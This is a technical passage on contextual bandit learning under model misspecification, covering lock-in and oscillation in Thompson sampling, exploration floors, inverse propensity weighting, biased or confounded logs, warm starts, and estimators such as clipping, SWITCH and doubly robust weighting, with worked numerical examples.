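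Dai and colleagues list zero regret for uniform dominance in their two-arm results, but this holds only under the condition in the table. Suppose the true means are 1 and 2, model A predicts 2 and 1, and model B predicts −1 and 4. Model A is off by 1 on each arm and model B by 2, so the learner becomes certain of A and picks the worse arm. Their formula for larger sets of models does cover this case.

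The same two models can produce all three regimes. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, model A predicts rewards of 1 for arm 1 and −1 for arm 2, and model B predicts the reverse. Arm 1 is always better, and only the true means change. With true means of 0.6 and 0.2, the drifts are 1.2 and −0.4, and the learner became certain of either A or B. With 0.7 and −0.7, both drifts are 1.4, and the learner became certain of A. With −0.2 and −0.6, the drifts are −0.4 and 1.2, and beliefs kept fluctuating. Each simulation had 500 cases and 300 repetitions.

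The classification also applies to a firm that chooses between a high and a low price. The firm considers two models, one with high demand and one with low demand, and both make the same wrong, fixed assumption about how strongly customers react to price. If the firm overestimates their reaction, it eventually settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. If it underestimates their reaction, it may switch between the prices for ever. In that case, the high price brings fewer sales than either model predicts, which favours the low-demand model and so the low price. The low price then brings more sales than either model predicts, which favours the high-demand model and so the high price.

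With many candidate models, fluctuation among all of them is unlikely because it requires a mixture of the models at which the expected drifts cancel out. Dai and colleagues show that if the drifts are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−M) for M models, or about 0.2% for ten models. More often, the learner discards some of the models and then either settles on one or fluctuates among the rest. Randomisation is not the only cause of unstable behaviour. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* reports that LinUCB can also fail to settle on a policy under misspecification.

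### Locking on to the worse arm

Two small cases, again with normal rewards of variance 1, make the mechanism concrete. In the first, the true means are 1 and 2, so arm 2 is better. Model A predicts 1 and 0, and model B predicts 0 and 2. Each model is exactly right about the arm that it ranks first and wrong about the other. The drifts are

Δ₁ = ½ [ (1 − 0)² − (1 − 1)² ] = 0.5,

Δ₂ = ½ [ (2 − 2)² − (2 − 0)² ] = −2.

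In this self-confirming regime, the expected change in the log-odds is zero at π = 0.8. Above that point, the learner picks arm 1 so often that its belief in A tends to grow, and below it, the belief tends to shrink. A learner that starts at π = 0.5 therefore tends to move towards B and the better arm, but a few lucky rewards from arm 1 can push it past 0.8.

If the learner settles on arm 1, it loses 1 per case for ever. Once it is 99.9% sure of A, the probability that it ever picks arm 2 again is below 14%. This bound comes from adding up the probabilities of picking arm 2 in all later cases. The probability of settling on each arm has no simple formula. An appendix by Dai and colleagues nevertheless equates the probability of settling on A with the balance point, here 0.8, but their main theorem defines the balance point differently. A higher balance point actually makes it harder for the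 learner to become certain of A.

A comparison with a correct model shows that the trouble comes from B's small error about arm 1. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call a reward function a "decoy" if it ranks a worse arm first and is exactly right about that arm. Model A is a decoy. They prove that a greedy learner can get stuck on a decoy forever, even if the true reward function is among those it can choose from.

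Thompson sampling would recover from its mistake if B correctly predicted the rewards of both arms. Both models would then predict the same reward for arm 1, so pulling it would leave the learner's probability for B unchanged, while pulls of arm 2 would favour B. But in the example B predicts 0 for arm 1, so pulls of that arm count against B on average. The learner becomes less and less likely to pull arm 2, even though those pulls would show its mistake.

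### Oscillating for ever

In the second case, the true means are 1 and 0, so arm 1 is better. Model A predicts 3 and 0, and model B predicts 1 and 1.5. The drifts are

Δ₁ = ½ [ (1 − 1)² − (1 − 3)² ] = −2,

Δ₂ = ½ [ (0 − 1.5)² − (0 − 0)² ] = 1.125.

Model A ranks the arms correctly but predicts a reward of 3 from arm 1. A learner that uses A picks arm 1, receives only 1 on average, and lowers its confidence in A. It then switches to model B, picks arm 2, receives 0 on average instead of the 1.5 that B predicts, and returns to A.

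The long-run share of each arm follows from the drifts. Since the log-odds neither rise nor fall for ever, their average change must be zero. If q is arm 1's share of the pulls, then

−2q + 1.125(1 − q) = 0,

so q = 0.36. The learner picks the worse arm in 64% of cases and loses 0.64 per case on average, however long it runs.

### What weights and a floor would change

An exploration floor is a minimum probability ε for every arm, as in the Kenya and Nigeria experiment. *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) uses one in a method for surveys in which participants recruit others with coupons. The method also caps each probability at 1 − ε, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

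A floor makes it safe to apply inverse propensity weights to the log-likelihood. The following is a calculation from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose the learner picks arm 1 with a probability p that always stays between ε and 1 − ε. Before it adds the log of the likelihood ratio to S, it divides it by the probability of the arm that it picked. The expected change in S becomes

p · (Δ₁/p) + (1 − p) · (Δ₂/(1 − p)) = Δ₁ + Δ₂.

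The propensities cancel, so the expected change is the sum of the drifts. It no longer depends on the learner's beliefs, so those beliefs can't be self-confirming or self-defeating. By the formula for Δᵢ, the sum is half of B's total squared error over the two arms minus half of A's. The learner therefore becomes certain of the model with the smaller total squared error.

In the first case, the sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the learner settles on B and the better arm. In the second, it is −2 + 1.125 = −0.875, so the learner again settles on B, which now ranks the worse arm first. Model B has a total squared error of 2.25, compared with 4 for model A, although only A ranks the arms correctly. The table gives the long-run regret per case with and without a floor of 5%:

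| Method | True means 1 and 2 | True means 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0 or 1, depending on chance | 0.64 |
| With a floor, no weights | 0.05 or 0.95, depending on chance | 0.64 |
| With a floor and weights | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The floor limits the weights to at most 1/ε, which keeps the noise small enough for the average change to approach its expected value. Without a floor, a learner that assigns A a probability near 1 in the first case may never pick arm 2 again, leaving no new observations of that arm to weight.

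The floor alone fixes neither case. In the first, a learner that is almost certain of A still picks arm 2 5% of the time, but the expected change in the log-odds is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.375, so its belief in A keeps growing. Only a floor above 20% would reverse this. Forced exploration worked for Phan and colleagues because the correct reward model was available, whereas here the learner explores forever and still favours the wrong model. In the second case, arm 1's share stays at 36% with any floor below 36%, because the average change in the log-odds must still be zero.

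In both cases, the arms' average rewards would reveal the better arm, as long as the learner keeps pulling both. The learner fails because it uses the rewards only to choose between its two models. BLTS fits a separate model to each arm, so it is less restricted and these numbers do not predict its performance. But BLTS also minimises squared error, which can lead to a wrong choice, as in the three-context example.

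### What a floor costs

A fixed probability floor makes the learner keep picking inferior arms indefinitely. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by 1, a 5% floor lowers the expected reward by 0.05 per case even after the learner has found the better arm, which adds up to 500 over 10,000 cases. In the misinformation experiment by Offer-Westort and colleagues, the floors for all the treatments added up to a tenth of the total probability.

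A floor that shrinks over time forces fewer pulls of the worse arm. A floor of 1/√t forces about 200 in the first 10,000 cases and 2,000 in the first million, whereas a fixed floor of 5% would force 50,000 in the first million. In the first case above, the weighted learner would still settle on the better arm with the 1/√t floor, because the variance of the weighted terms grows no faster than √t, which is slow enough for their average to converge. The same argument fails for a floor of 1/t, which is enough for Phan and colleagues' repair, so weighting needs more exploration than their method does.

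The best floor depends on how far the model can be trusted. If the model is correct, Thompson sampling usually explores enough without a floor, and the extra pulls are mostly waste. If the model is wrong, the floor ensures that the learner collects the data needed to detect the error, but the learner also needs a method that uses those data.

### When varied contexts replace deliberate exploration

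In the bake-off, a greedy learner did well without deliberate exploration, perhaps because different contexts favoured different arms. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out a condition under which this is enough. They assume that each arm's expected reward is truly linear and that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Their condition, which they call covariate diversity, requires a positive number λ₀ such that for every vector u,

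λ_min( E[ xxᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

Here 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} equals 1 for contexts on one side of a plane through the origin and 0 for the others, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. The condition means contexts on either side of any such plane vary in every direction.

With two arms, a greedy learner divides the contexts along such a plane, where the two predictions are equal. Each arm then keeps receiving contexts varied enough to determine all its coefficients, whatever the current estimates are. Bastani and colleagues prove that regret grows like log T, the best possible rate, provided that near-ties between the arms are not too common.

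The condition holds for many distributions that are symmetric around zero, but it fails if the model has an intercept. An intercept is a feature that always equals 1, so a vector u that puts −1 on this feature and 0 on the others has no contexts on its side of the plane. One arm can then have the higher estimated reward in every context, so the learner never tries the other. A third arm causes a similar problem even without an intercept. Suppose there is one feature and the estimated slopes of three arms are 1, 0.2 and −1. The arm with the slope of 0.2 never has the highest estimated reward, so a greedy learner would not discover it if the true slope were 2. The simulation with the misleading starting data had both three arms and intercepts.

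When the condition fails, the greedy learner still succeeds with some probability, but its average regret can be proportional to T. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and tests whether each arm receives varied enough contexts for its estimates to converge at the best possible rate. If not, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores. In their simulations, Greedy-First did better than Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, even without covariate diversity.

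Random noise in the contexts can also make up for an unfavourable sequence. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) adds independent normal noise to every feature of contexts chosen by an adversary. The greedy learner's average regret then tends to zero, but the regret bound worsens as the noise shrinks.

Diverse contexts provide less exploration when the reward model is more flexible. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning succeeds for linear contextual bandits with sufficiently diverse contexts, but fails for almost all problems in which the reward function only has to be Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded. A flexible model learns mainly from similar contexts, so pulling an arm in one region reveals little about its value elsewhere. An analyst who chooses a flexible model to avoid misspecification may therefore need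 more deliberate exploration.

All these guarantees for greedy learning assume realizability, and varied contexts are not enough without it. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, arm 1's expected reward is |x|, and arm 2's is always 0, so arm 1 is never worse. These contexts satisfy covariate diversity for a greedy learner that fits lines through the origin. But if its first estimate of arm 1's slope is positive, the learner picks arm 1 only for positive x, where the line y = x fits perfectly. It picks arm 2 for negative x, so its average loss over all cases is 0.25. Thompson sampling can get stuck in the same way, because its draws concentrate around the same line.

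Adding an intercept doesn't by itself change the learner's choices, since y = x is still the best fit to the data it collects, but it makes a correction possible. With a floor and inverse propensity weights, the fit approaches the flat line y = ½, and the learner prefers arm 1 everywhere. In this example, a floor of 5% is enough even without weights. The first pulls of arm 1 at negative x move the fitted line towards 0.24 + 0.57x, which makes arm 1 look better for all x above about −0.42. The learner then picks arm 1 more often at negative x, which flattens the line further until arm 1 looks better everywhere.

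## What if the log was produced by someone else's policy?

Weighting can correct a log produced by another policy only under conditions that normally hold when a bandit collects its own data. The analyst must know the propensities, and the logging policy must have given every relevant arm a positive probability in every context. The policy must not have acted on information missing from the log, and the logged contexts must resemble future ones. When one of these conditions fails, more data of the same kind usually does not help, but a modest amount of new randomised data can. The old data may still help a new learner improve faster at the start, provided the learner can detect when the old data are misleading.

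### Propensities that the analyst has to estimate

Many logs show which arm each case received but not how likely that choice was. The analyst then estimates the propensities from the recorded contexts and arms, for example with a logistic regression. Suppose that at some context an arm has expected reward μ, true propensity p and estimated propensity p̂. With z equal to 1 if the logger chose the arm and 0 otherwise, the weighted reward at that context averages

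E[ z r / p̂ ] = (p / p̂) μ.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that the bias in a policy's estimated value has the same magnitude as the average of μ(1 − p/p̂) over contexts. In the three-context example, the arm had an average reward of 4 at context 2 and a propensity of 0.1 there. If the analyst estimates that propensity as 0.2, the estimated average reward at context 2 drops to 2. An estimate of 0.05 raises it to 8.

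A weighted regression is less sensitive to these errors. The same two errors change the fitted line's prediction at context 2 from 3.67, with exact weights, to 3.43 and 3.82. The line depends only on the relative weights, so doubling all of an arm's estimated propensities would leave it unchanged, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty.

Small propensities are the hardest to estimate accurately enough for weighting. An estimate that is one percentage point too low makes the weight 2% too large if the true propensity is 50%, but doubles it if the true propensity is 2%. As Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, this is why proofs for estimated propensities usually require overlap for every arm at every context.

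The formula of Dudík and colleagues assumes that the estimated propensities come from separate data. With only a few distinct contexts, using the same data can help. If p̂ is the share of a context's cases that received the arm, the weighted estimate equals the arm's average observed reward there, and chance errors in the share cancel out. With many features, the analyst needs a model of the propensities, and a longer log won't remove the errors caused by giving that model the wrong form.

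### Arms that the logger never tried

If the logging policy gives an arm a propensity of zero, the log contains no observations of that arm to weight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that inverse propensity scoring in effect treats such an arm as having a reward of zero. The error in a policy's estimated value is therefore exactly the reward the policy would earn from these arms.

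The estimate counts untried arms as worth 0, so the harm depends on how the analyst codes the rewards. Zero is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so the learner avoids those arms, but it is the best possible reward on a scale from −1 to 0. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried arms 60% of the time and those arms are worth −1, the estimate leaves out −0.6 of its value. Both policies then appear to be worth −0.1, even with infinite data.

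An analyst can detect the problem from the log. For any policy, the analyst divides the probability with which it would choose each logged arm by that arm's propensity, then averages the results over the log. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average is 1 minus the probability that the policy puts on untried arms. If a policy chooses equally among four arms and the logger used only three of them, the average will be close to 0.75. The test relies on correct propensities, so an average far from 1 can also mean that the propensities are wrong.

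The analyst can forbid untried arms, which requires evaluating the old policy at every new context to see what it could have chosen. Another option is to fill in their rewards with either the lowest possible value or a regression model's prediction. Sachdeva and colleagues also propose allowing only policies that rarely choose untried arms, using the average weight to enforce the limit. In practice, they add a constant to every logged reward before weighting. Untried arms still count as zero, so a larger constant makes them look worse.

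They tested these options on CIFAR10, a collection of photos in ten classes, and on credit-card data, setting all propensities below 1% to zero. Forbidding untried arms did poorly, perhaps because it often ruled out the best one. Restricting the policies did well on both datasets, and so did the doubly robust method, which fills in the missing rewards with a regression. But when the regression could use only some of the features, every method that relied on it did much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. Extrapolation therefore brings back the problem of a wrong reward model for the untried arms, where the log has no data to correct it.

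Jin and colleagues take a pessimistic approach. They estimate the value Q̂(π) of each policy π by a doubly robust form of inverse propensity weighting, subtract a margin R(π) for its possible error, and choose the policy π̂ with the highest result. If the margins hold for all policies at once and π* is the best policy, then

Q(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ Q(π*) − 2R(π*).

The loss is thus at most twice the margin of the best policy, however poorly the log covers the others. Suppose that policy A has an estimated value of 0.60 with a margin of 0.05, and policy B has 0.70 with a margin of 0.30. B has the higher estimate, but the pessimistic rule picks A, because A is worth at least 0.55 and B may be worth only 0.40.

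This method needs known propensities but no correct reward model. Its loss shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of logged cases, if the propensities of the arms the best policy would choose stay above a fixed minimum. Other arms' propensities may fall to zero at any speed. Logs from a successful bandit fit this condition well, since the bandit explores bad arms less and less. Logs from a misled bandit fail it, as in the simulation with misleading starting data, where the neglected arm was the best one for most contexts. A pessimistic learner would neglect that arm too. The analyst cannot check the condition directly because the best policy is unknown.

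### Information that the log leaves out

Doctors may choose a treatment partly because of something they never write down. Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao (2025), in *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine*, describe patients with severe symptoms who get more aggressive medication and also have poorer outcomes. An analyst who ignores severity may conclude that the medication works badly, a problem statisticians call confounding.

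Suppose that half of the patients are severely ill, and that doctors give a drug to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 70% to 80% in mild ones. A log that omits severity shows only the overall recovery rates, which are 48% with the drug and 62% without it. The drug therefore appears to lower recovery by 14 percentage points, although it raises recovery by 10 points in both groups. Weighting by recorded features doesn't correct this error, because as far as the log shows, every patient had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so every weight is 2.

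The derivation of the weighted fit does not hold here, because the doctor's choice carries information about the outcome. It would hold if the log contained the actual probability of each choice, 80% or 20%. Weighting by those probabilities gives the correct recovery rates of 60% and 50%, even without a record of severity. Doctors seldom record such probabilities, but an algorithm can store its propensities when it makes a choice. This is another reason to do so, since a later analyst may not have all the features the algorithm used.

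Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, work out what a linear regression learns from such a log. Their example is a set of chemotherapy records from which privacy rules have removed patients' socioeconomic characteristics. As the log grows, the fitted coefficients of the visible features converge to

w_visible + R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂ w_hidden.

Here w_visible and w_hidden are the true coefficients of an arm. Among the cases that received the arm, R₁₁ contains the average products of the visible features with one another, and R₁₂ contains their average products with the hidden features. Suppose there is one visible feature with a true coefficient of 1 and one hidden feature with a true coefficient of 2, and the hidden feature is on average half the visible one in these cases. The regression then finds a slope of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, twice the visible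 feature's true coefficient. Under a different logging policy, the factor of 0.5 would change, and so would the slope. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the log alone cannot determine the true coefficients without further assumptions, because different coefficients can produce the same data.

### A different mix of contexts

A log may also come from a different population. Suppose that 80% of visitors to an old site were young and 20% were older, while a new site is expected to have the reverse. Young visitors click on a certain article 10% of the time and older ones 2%. The old site showed its articles at random, so its log gives an accurate average click rate of 8.4% for that site. On the new site, the rate will be 3.6%. Weighting each logged visit by the density ratio of the contexts, which is 0.25 for young visitors and 4 for older ones, corrects the estimate.

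If the old site also had only a 10% chance of showing the article to older visitors, each of those observations needs a weight of 4/0.1, or 40. Two moderate differences can therefore multiply into a very large weight. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) handles this in the reward model, whose prediction combines a value learned from the log with a base value that the analyst sets in advance. The rarer a combination of context and arm is in the log compared with its future use, the closer the prediction is to the base value.

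In their experiments on benchmark datasets, this method beat the alternatives in more than 90% of the conditions in which only the policy changed, and in more than 72% when the contexts could change as well. Where the log has little data, its accuracy depends on the base value, which is an assumption. Like any density-ratio method, it also requires that the reward for a given context and arm has stayed the same. This requirement fails if a hidden feature is distributed differently in the new population. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies offline contextual bandits with both hidden features and a change in population.

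### What fresh randomised data repairs

A learner that can assign arms to new cases at random no longer depends on how the old log arose:

| Fault in the old log | What new randomised data provides |
|---|---|
| Unknown propensities | Exact propensities, if the learner stores them |
| Arms never tried at some contexts | Observations of those arms |
| Choices that reflect missing information | Choices that depend only on recorded features and chance |
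| A different mix of contexts | Cases from the current population |

In the drug example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 400 new patients receives the drug. The expected difference in recovery is then the true 10 points, with a standard error of about 5. That is imprecise, but enough to reject the 14-point harm that the old log would show even with a million patients. The coin toss works even if nobody records severity, because it does not depend on severity.

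Fresh data can also go only where the log is silent. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, use the log's estimates for arms with plenty of old data and explore only the others. With K arms, of which the log covers L, their regret bound is of the order of

ε S (T − T′) + √((K − L) T′),

where ε is the error in the coefficients from the log, S is the maximum length of a context vector, and T′ is the number of the T new cases in which the learner picks an uncovered arm. If the log covers 15 of 20 arms, the second part is at most half of the √(KT) for a learner that starts from nothing. The first part grows in proportion to the number of cases because the algorithm never updates the covered arms. An error worth 0.01 per case adds up to 100 over 10,000 cases.

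Tran-The and colleagues assume that each arm's reward is linear, so ε shrinks as the log grows. If the model is misspecified, freezing the estimate from the log makes the bias from the old policy's choices permanent.

A confounded log is still useful if the learner can see all the features of new cases. In the example with one visible and one hidden feature, the log gives the equation w_visible + 0.5 w_hidden = 2, which leaves only one of the two weights to find. In general, if the log records L of d features, Tennenholtz and colleagues reduce the problem from d dimensions to d − L. The learner can't get the factor of 0.5 from the log alone, but can estimate it by checking which arm the old policy would choose for new, fully observed cases. If the old policy is no longer available, the learner needs some other bound on this factor.

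Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao use a confounded log to build a prior for Thompson sampling. They apply a version of the LASSO that corrects for hidden factors, keep the features with clearly nonzero coefficients, and set the prior from the estimates and their standard errors. Features missing from the log get a vague prior. In simulations, including one built from a cardiovascular risk dataset, the method had lower regret than standard LinTS. The correction assumes a linear model in which the recorded features partly reflect the hidden ones, and the online learner must observe every relevant feature.

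### Warm starts with misleading data

A warm start means giving a bandit old data before its first choice. If those data are misleading, a large amount of them can keep the learner choosing the worse arm for a long time. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two arms and no contexts. Suppose the old data put the arms' rewards at 0.50 and 0.45, but the true values are now 0.50 and 0.55. An upper-confidence-bound learner typically adds √(2 log t / n) to an arm's estimate, where t is the number of cases so far and n is the arm's number of observations. With 10,000 old observations of the second arm, this bonus exceeds the 0.05 gap between the estimates only when log t is above 12.5, or after about 270,000 cases. By then, the learner has lost more than 13,000 in reward. A learner that ignored the old data would have found the better arm far sooner.

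The ARRoW-CB algorithm uses the new data to set how much weight the old data gets. It trains several policies, each with a different weighting of old and new examples, and scores each by inverse propensity weighting on new cases the policy has not been trained on. It then follows the policy with the best score, except for a small share of uniformly random choices. If the candidate weights include zero for the old data, the regret bound is never much worse than without a warm start. The proof compares the learner with the best policy in a stated class and doesn't assume a correct reward model.

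Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 524 datasets from the bake-off, with old labels that were correct, randomly wrong or systematically wrong. Only this algorithm was best or close to best in all conditions. When every old label was wrong, ignoring the old data worked slightly better. The gap narrowed when the share of random choices rose from 1.25% to 10%, because the algorithm detected the bad labels sooner.

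An ordinary log would help less than these warm-start examples did, because each example showed the reward of every arm, not just the chosen one, as when an editor labels all the articles for a visitor. By their calculation, if old and new rewards agree, one such example is worth K/ε bandit observations, where K is the number of arms and ε is the share of random choices. With two arms and an ε of 1.25%, that is 160 observations. They also assume that old and new contexts come from the same distribution.

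Old data may be reliable for some features but not for others. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, let the analyst state how much each coefficient, or combination of coefficients, may have changed. For instance, the analyst might specify that the effect of a visitor's age has changed by at most 0.1 and the effect of the device by at most 1. The learner then calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm, one from the new data alone and one from the old and new data combined, with an allowance for these changes. It uses the lower of the two, so the old data affect the bound only when they tighten it.

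If the stated limits are right, the regret is at most of order √(dT) up to logarithms, the usual rate for a learner without a log. It can fall to about √(rT) if the old data are unbiased and cover only r of the d directions poorly. If the limits are too tight, the guarantee no longer holds. Han and colleagues therefore also give a version that learns the limits by repeatedly comparing the old estimates with those from new data, but this version is more cautious.

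They also prove that a single limit ρ on the total change is not enough, since even a learner given the exact old coefficients can have regret of the order of ρT or √(dT), whichever is smaller. Bias adds less regret in pricing, because revenue changes little near the best price. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) gives a bound in which a bias of at most V adds regret of about V² per case. A bias of 0.1 then adds about 0.01 per case, compared with about 0.1 in the worst case for a linear bandit.

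### How far to explore beyond the log

Even with accurate old data, a learner must choose between relying on what the log supports and trying something new. If few cases remain, exploration may never make up for the reward it loses. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) presents LinOtO, an algorithm that manages this choice with an exploration budget. LinOtO sets a baseline reward slightly below what the log guarantees. Suppose the baseline is 0.40 and the safest action guarantees 0.42. Each safe choice then adds 0.02 to the budget. An exploratory action that guarantees only 0.20 falls 0.20 short of the baseline and uses that much of the budget, so the learner can take one after about ten safe choices. As it learns more, the guarantees rise, and exploration eventually makes up for the lost reward.

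In their simulations with 100 actions, a purely pessimistic learner kept losing reward at a constant rate when the log did not include the best action. LinOtO behaved similarly at first but then found better actions. When the log did include the best action, the pessimistic learner had almost no regret, and LinOtO lost a little reward by exploring. The guarantees require a correct linear model, unchanged rewards, and a log with a fixed number of observations per action, which excludes logs from another bandit.

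For Thompson sampling, a bad warm start acts as a wrong prior. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, a strongly biased warm start harmed both a greedy learner and Thompson sampling. A rule that also weighs how much the learner would learn from each choice did better than both of them and an upper-confidence-bound rule. When the warm start was accurate, the upper-confidence-bound rule did best.

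A misspecified reward model can make old data look biased even if the rewards have not changed. In the earlier example of an arm with expected reward x², a line fitted to a log with only positive x rises, while a line fitted to data from all contexts is flat. A learner that compares the two would wrongly conclude that the rewards have shifted. Discounting the old data is still sensible here, but the regret bounds of Han and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that old and new rewards are each exactly linear.

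## How can the variance of the weights be contained, and at what cost?

Weighting corrects bias in a bandit's data, but large weights make the estimates noisy. A learner can reduce the noise by capping the weights or by relying on a reward model where observations are scarce, but both can bring back some of the bias. It can also choose rare arms more often, which lowers its reward if those arms are poor.

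### Why small propensities make estimates noisy

Take an arm with expected reward μ and propensity p at some context, and let the rewards have noise with variance σ². A case contributes r/p to the weighted estimate of μ if the learner chose the arm, and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is μ, and its variance is

σ²/p + μ²(1 − p)/p.

The first part comes from noise in the rewards. The second comes from chance in how often the learner picks the arm, and it remains even if the rewards have no noise. With μ = 4, no noise and a propensity of 1%, the learner has a 37% chance of never picking the arm in 100 cases, which makes the estimate 0. Picking it once gives an estimate of 4, twice gives 8 and three times gives 12. The estimate is correct on average, but it differs from 4 in 63% of samples of 100 cases.

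*Double Clipping* (2023) notes that too much randomisation in data logging can make a service worse for its users, while too little produces an occasional huge weight.

A common measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an observation's weight. If all observations are equally noisy, it is the number of equally weighted observations whose average would be as precise as the weighted average. With only 100 cases at each context, the earlier arm with rewards 0, 1 and 4 at contexts 0, 1 and 2 and propensities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would receive 80, 80 and 10 cases, or 170 in all. Each case has a weight of 1.25 at contexts 0 and 1 and 10 at context 2. The 170 weights add up to 300 and their squares to 1,250, of which the ten observations at context 2 contribute 1,000. The effective sample size is therefore 300²/1,250 = 72.

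### Clipping the weights

Clipping propensities at 0.2 reduces the weight of each observation at context 2 from 10 to 5. This raises the effective sample size from 72 to 125, but lowers the line's prediction at context 2 from 3.67 to 3.43. If a rival arm is worth 3.5 there, the learner makes the wrong choice again, as it did with direct regression. Any threshold above one sixth would lead to the same wrong choice. The threshold of 0.1 that Dimakopoulou and colleagues give as an example would leave these weights unchanged.

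More data makes the problem worse, because clipping changes the value that the estimate approaches. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the learner knows the rival's value, and each context has its expected number of observations. After 300 cases, the learner correctly prefers the first arm 73% of the time without clipping and 38% of the time with it. After 3,000 cases, it does so 98% of the time without clipping and 17% with it.

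Clipping helps only if noise is a bigger problem than the bias clipping introduces. With 300 cases, it lowers the mean squared error at context 2 only if the noise's standard deviation is above about 3.8, which is nearly the whole range of the arm's expected rewards. A learner can lower the threshold as data accumulate, and the bias disappears once the threshold is below the smallest propensity.

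*Early Stopping in Contextual Bandits and Inferences* (2025) uses the word "clipping" for an exploration floor. In the example, a floor of 0.2 would give the arm 20 observations at context 2, each with a weight of 5. The effective sample size would be 120, almost as high as with clipped weights, and the line would still predict 3.67. The floor would require ten more pulls at context 2, which would reduce the reward if another arm is better there.

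### Dividing by the total weight

Clipping distorts a plain weighted average more than a fitted line. At context 2, clipping the weights from 10 to 5 lowers the estimated average reward from 4 to 2. A self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight, which is 50 after clipping, instead of the number of cases, and gives 4 again. It also fixes the example with a propensity of 1%, where a single noise-free pull gives an estimate of exactly 4. Because the self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two random numbers, it usually has a small bias, which shrinks as data accumulate.

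With several contexts, normalisation corrects only part of the error from clipping. The arm's average reward over all three contexts is 1.67. The clipped weights give an estimate of 1.00, and normalisation raises it only to 1.20 because context 2 still has too small a share of the total weight. Normalisation does not help a weighted regression, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the fitted line only through the ridge penalty.

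### Using the model where the weights are large

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, propose an estimator called SWITCH, which uses weighted rewards where the weights are small and a reward model where they are large. To estimate the value of a policy π from n logged cases, it calculates

(1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢ rᵢ · 1{wᵢ ≤ τ} + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) f(xᵢ, a) · 1{w(xᵢ, a) > τ} ].

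Here w(x, a) is the probability that π chooses arm a at context x, divided by the arm's propensity in the log, and wᵢ is the value of w for the logged arm. The function f is the reward model, τ is a threshold, and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the three-context example, a policy that always picks the arm has the same weights as before. With τ = 5, SWITCH uses the weighted rewards at contexts 0 and 1 and the model at context 2. If the model is the direct regression, which predicts 2.77 there, the estimated value is 1.26 instead of 1.67. The estimate no longer depends on ten heavily weighted observations, but it now includes a third of the model's error at context 2.

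Wang and colleagues choose the threshold τ that minimises the sum of the estimated variance and an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound is cautious because it assumes that the model is wrong by the largest possible reward wherever it replaces the weights. For example, if the largest possible reward is 4 and there is no noise, the rule would switch to the model at context 2 only if there were fewer than about 28 cases.

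They also prove a limit on what any estimator can achieve without a trustworthy reward model. Suppose that contexts vary continuously, so that none repeats, and that the analyst knows only upper limits R on the expected reward and σ² on the noise variance. In large enough samples, the worst-case mean squared error of every estimator is then at least a fixed fraction of

E[ w² (σ² + R²) ] / n.

Plain inverse propensity weighting already has an error of this order, so a much more precise estimator must rely on a reward model that is at least roughly right.

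Such models are often good enough in practice. On ten classification datasets, Wang and colleagues compared SWITCH with plain, clipped and doubly robust weighting and with a reward model alone. The best version of SWITCH used the doubly robust estimator below the threshold, and on some datasets its error was orders of magnitude smaller. Its advantage grew when they added noise to the rewards. These tests estimated the value of a fixed policy, so they do not show how a bandit would perform if it used such estimates to choose arms.

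### What the doubly robust estimator adds

The doubly robust estimator uses the model and the weights together in every case. Each case contributes the model's prediction plus the weighted prediction error, f + (z/p̂)(r − f), where z is 1 if the learner chose the arm and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the propensity that the analyst uses. If the true propensity is p, the average contribution at a given context is

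f + (p/p̂)(μ − f) = μ + (f − μ)(1 − p/p̂).

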